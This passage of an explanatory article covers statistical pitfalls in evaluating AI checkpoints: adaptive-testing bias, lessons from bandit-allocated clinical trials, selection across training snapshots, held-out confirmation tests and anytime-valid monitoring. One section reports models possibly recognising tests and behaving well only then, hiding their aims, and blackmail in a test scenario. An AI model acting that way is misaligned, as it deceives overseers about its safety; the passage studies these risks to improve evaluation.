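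The two biases can have opposite effects on the measured average pass rate of the checkpoint finally chosen. When passes are the reward, adaptive testing lowers this average and picking the winner raises it. The earlier result on sequential halving shows that the evaluator cannot assume these effects cancel.

Nie and colleagues reduce the bias with an estimator that accounts for how the rule chose the tests. They also consider a simpler remedy, holding out independent data. An evaluator who starts by giving every checkpoint the same fixed number of tests can use only those results, since earlier results did not influence the number of tests.

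### What happened in simulated clinical trials

In the two-treatment drug trials described earlier, the Gittins index produced more successes than equal allocation but detected the better treatment less than half as often. Villar and colleagues also simulated trials with 423 patients, a control and three new treatments. The control and two of the new treatments worked for 30% of patients, and the third worked for 50%.

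| Rule | Average successes | Trials that detected the better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 148.0 | 81.4% |
| Thompson sampling | 172.2 | 88.4% |
| Controlled Gittins | 182.1 | 92.5% |
| Gittins index | 198.3 | 42.8% |

The Gittins index gave 83% of the patients the best treatment, which left about 24 patients for each of the other three. It failed to steer patients towards the best treatment in only 0.5% of these trials, compared with 27% for a rule that always chose the treatment with the highest estimated success rate. But the results were mostly too weak to show that the favoured treatment was better, because so few patients had received the control.

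The controlled version of the Gittins index corrects the pure index's low detection rate by assigning one patient in four to the control and using the index for the rest. It kept about two thirds of the pure index's extra successes and detected the better treatment more often than equal randomisation did. In a smaller trial with 80 patients and success rates from 30% to 60%, the pure index detected an effective treatment 0.2% of the time, compared with 30.0% for equal randomisation and 34.9% for the controlled version.

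A developer who wants to show that a new checkpoint is safer than the current model should reserve a fixed share of the tests for the current model, as the controlled version does. In the four-treatment trial, this reduced the number of successes from 198 to 182, a loss that would not matter for a release decision.

### Testing many snapshots with the same suite

Selection can also happen during training, because developers test a series of snapshots and may adjust the training in response. After Anthropic published its system card for the Claude 4 models in 2025, one critic argued that such a process proves little. If a developer keeps adjusting and retesting until a checkpoint passes enough of the suite, the released checkpoint is bound to pass. It might have learned to handle the particular cases in the suite while misbehaving on similar ones, it might recognise the tests and behave well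 only during them, or it might have passed by luck and be no safer than earlier snapshots.

Suppose each snapshot fails 5% of the time and the developer requires a snapshot to pass 50 tests without a failure. One snapshot has an 8% chance of passing. If the results of 20 snapshots were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 80%. Neighbouring snapshots tested on the same items would have fewer independent chances to pass, but the developer would still be reporting the best of several attempts.

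Researchers who had worked on the assessment disputed parts of this account. They said they had relied mainly on adaptive searches for bad behaviour, not on a fixed set of cases, and had made little attempt to train away some of the specific behaviours they found, such as blackmail in a test scenario. They also argued that earlier snapshots provide evidence against deception, since a model that was learning to hide its aims would probably have accidentally revealed them at some point. They added that the assessment was never meant as a full argument that the model was safe.

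The reply weakens the charge of training to a fixed test, but selection remains a problem. One of the researchers conceded that it also arises with adaptive searching, because a developer can keep training until its best red-teamers stop finding anything. The researchers had given less weight to tests that had informed the training, but had not deliberately kept any test unused until the end. Reserving one would answer the criticism most directly, provided the developer did not then train against it.

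### Confirming the choice

The simplest safeguard is to run a minimum number of tests on every checkpoint before the adaptive rule takes over. With 10 tests each, a checkpoint that fails 10% of the time has a 65% chance of showing at least one failure. With 20 tests each, the chance rises to 88%, but the minimum then takes half of a 400-test budget. The minimum protects good checkpoints from an unlucky start, and averages from these initial tests are free of adaptive bias. However, the initial tests are very unlikely to reveal failures that occur only 0.1% of the time.

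The chosen checkpoint then needs fresh tests, on items that played no part in choosing or training it. These results are free of the winner's luck, so the evaluator can apply the rule of three without a correction for the other nine. Setting them aside leaves less for the choice itself:

| Tests reserved for confirmation | Upper limit if none fail | Left for each of ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
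| 0 | No fresh evidence | 40 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 20 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 |

A developer who mainly cares whether the released model is under a limit should favour the lower rows. Choosing a checkpoint a point or two worse than the best matters less if the final test can detect a checkpoint that is over the limit.

The developer should also decide in advance what happens if the candidate fails. Testing each runner-up in turn until one passes would bring back the selection bias. If the developer allows two attempts, each with half of the permitted error and fresh items, the number of clean tests required for a 1% limit rises from 299 to 368 per attempt.

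No allocation of tests can correct for a model that recognises when it is being tested. Anthropic chose not to report full results from one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because of this problem, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025).

Evaluators often watch results as they arrive and stop when the answer looks clear. Ordinary 95% limits do not account for this. Suppose a checkpoint fails exactly 5% of the time, and an evaluator recalculates the upper limit after every test, stopping as soon as the limit falls below 5%. The evaluator has about a 12% chance of wrongly clearing the checkpoint within 200 tests, because there are many chances to stop during a lucky run.

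Evaluators can use limits that remain valid under continuous monitoring, and a simple version works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 5% or more. To bet on a rate of 1%, the evaluator multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95 after each pass and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure. If the true rate is 5%, the expected stake stays at 1, and if the rate is higher, the expected stake shrinks. In both cases, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after every test and clear the checkpoint when it reaches 20.

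| Failures so far | Tests needed with one planned look | Tests needed with constant monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

Monitoring takes about a quarter more tests in this example, and the guarantee holds even if an adaptive rule decides when each checkpoint gets its next test. To extend the guarantee to the choice among ten checkpoints, the evaluator can raise the threshold from 20 to 200, which takes 129 clean tests instead of 73.

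The same idea works with automated judges and human audits. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, send people the answers whose correct labels are hardest to predict. They combine those labels with judge scores in an interval that stays valid at every step. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, their method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to a width of 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. An interval that wide can't confirm a failure rate of 1%, so audits on this scale suit common failures better than rare ones.

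Such guarantees can also be too conservative to be useful. In one simulation by Ao and colleagues with four configurations, the intervals contained the true values in all 1,000 runs, but after 2,000 rounds they were not narrow enough to identify the best configuration in any run. A developer with only 400 tests would do better to choose the checkpoint by a simple rule and reserve a fixed number of tests for one planned analysis at the end.
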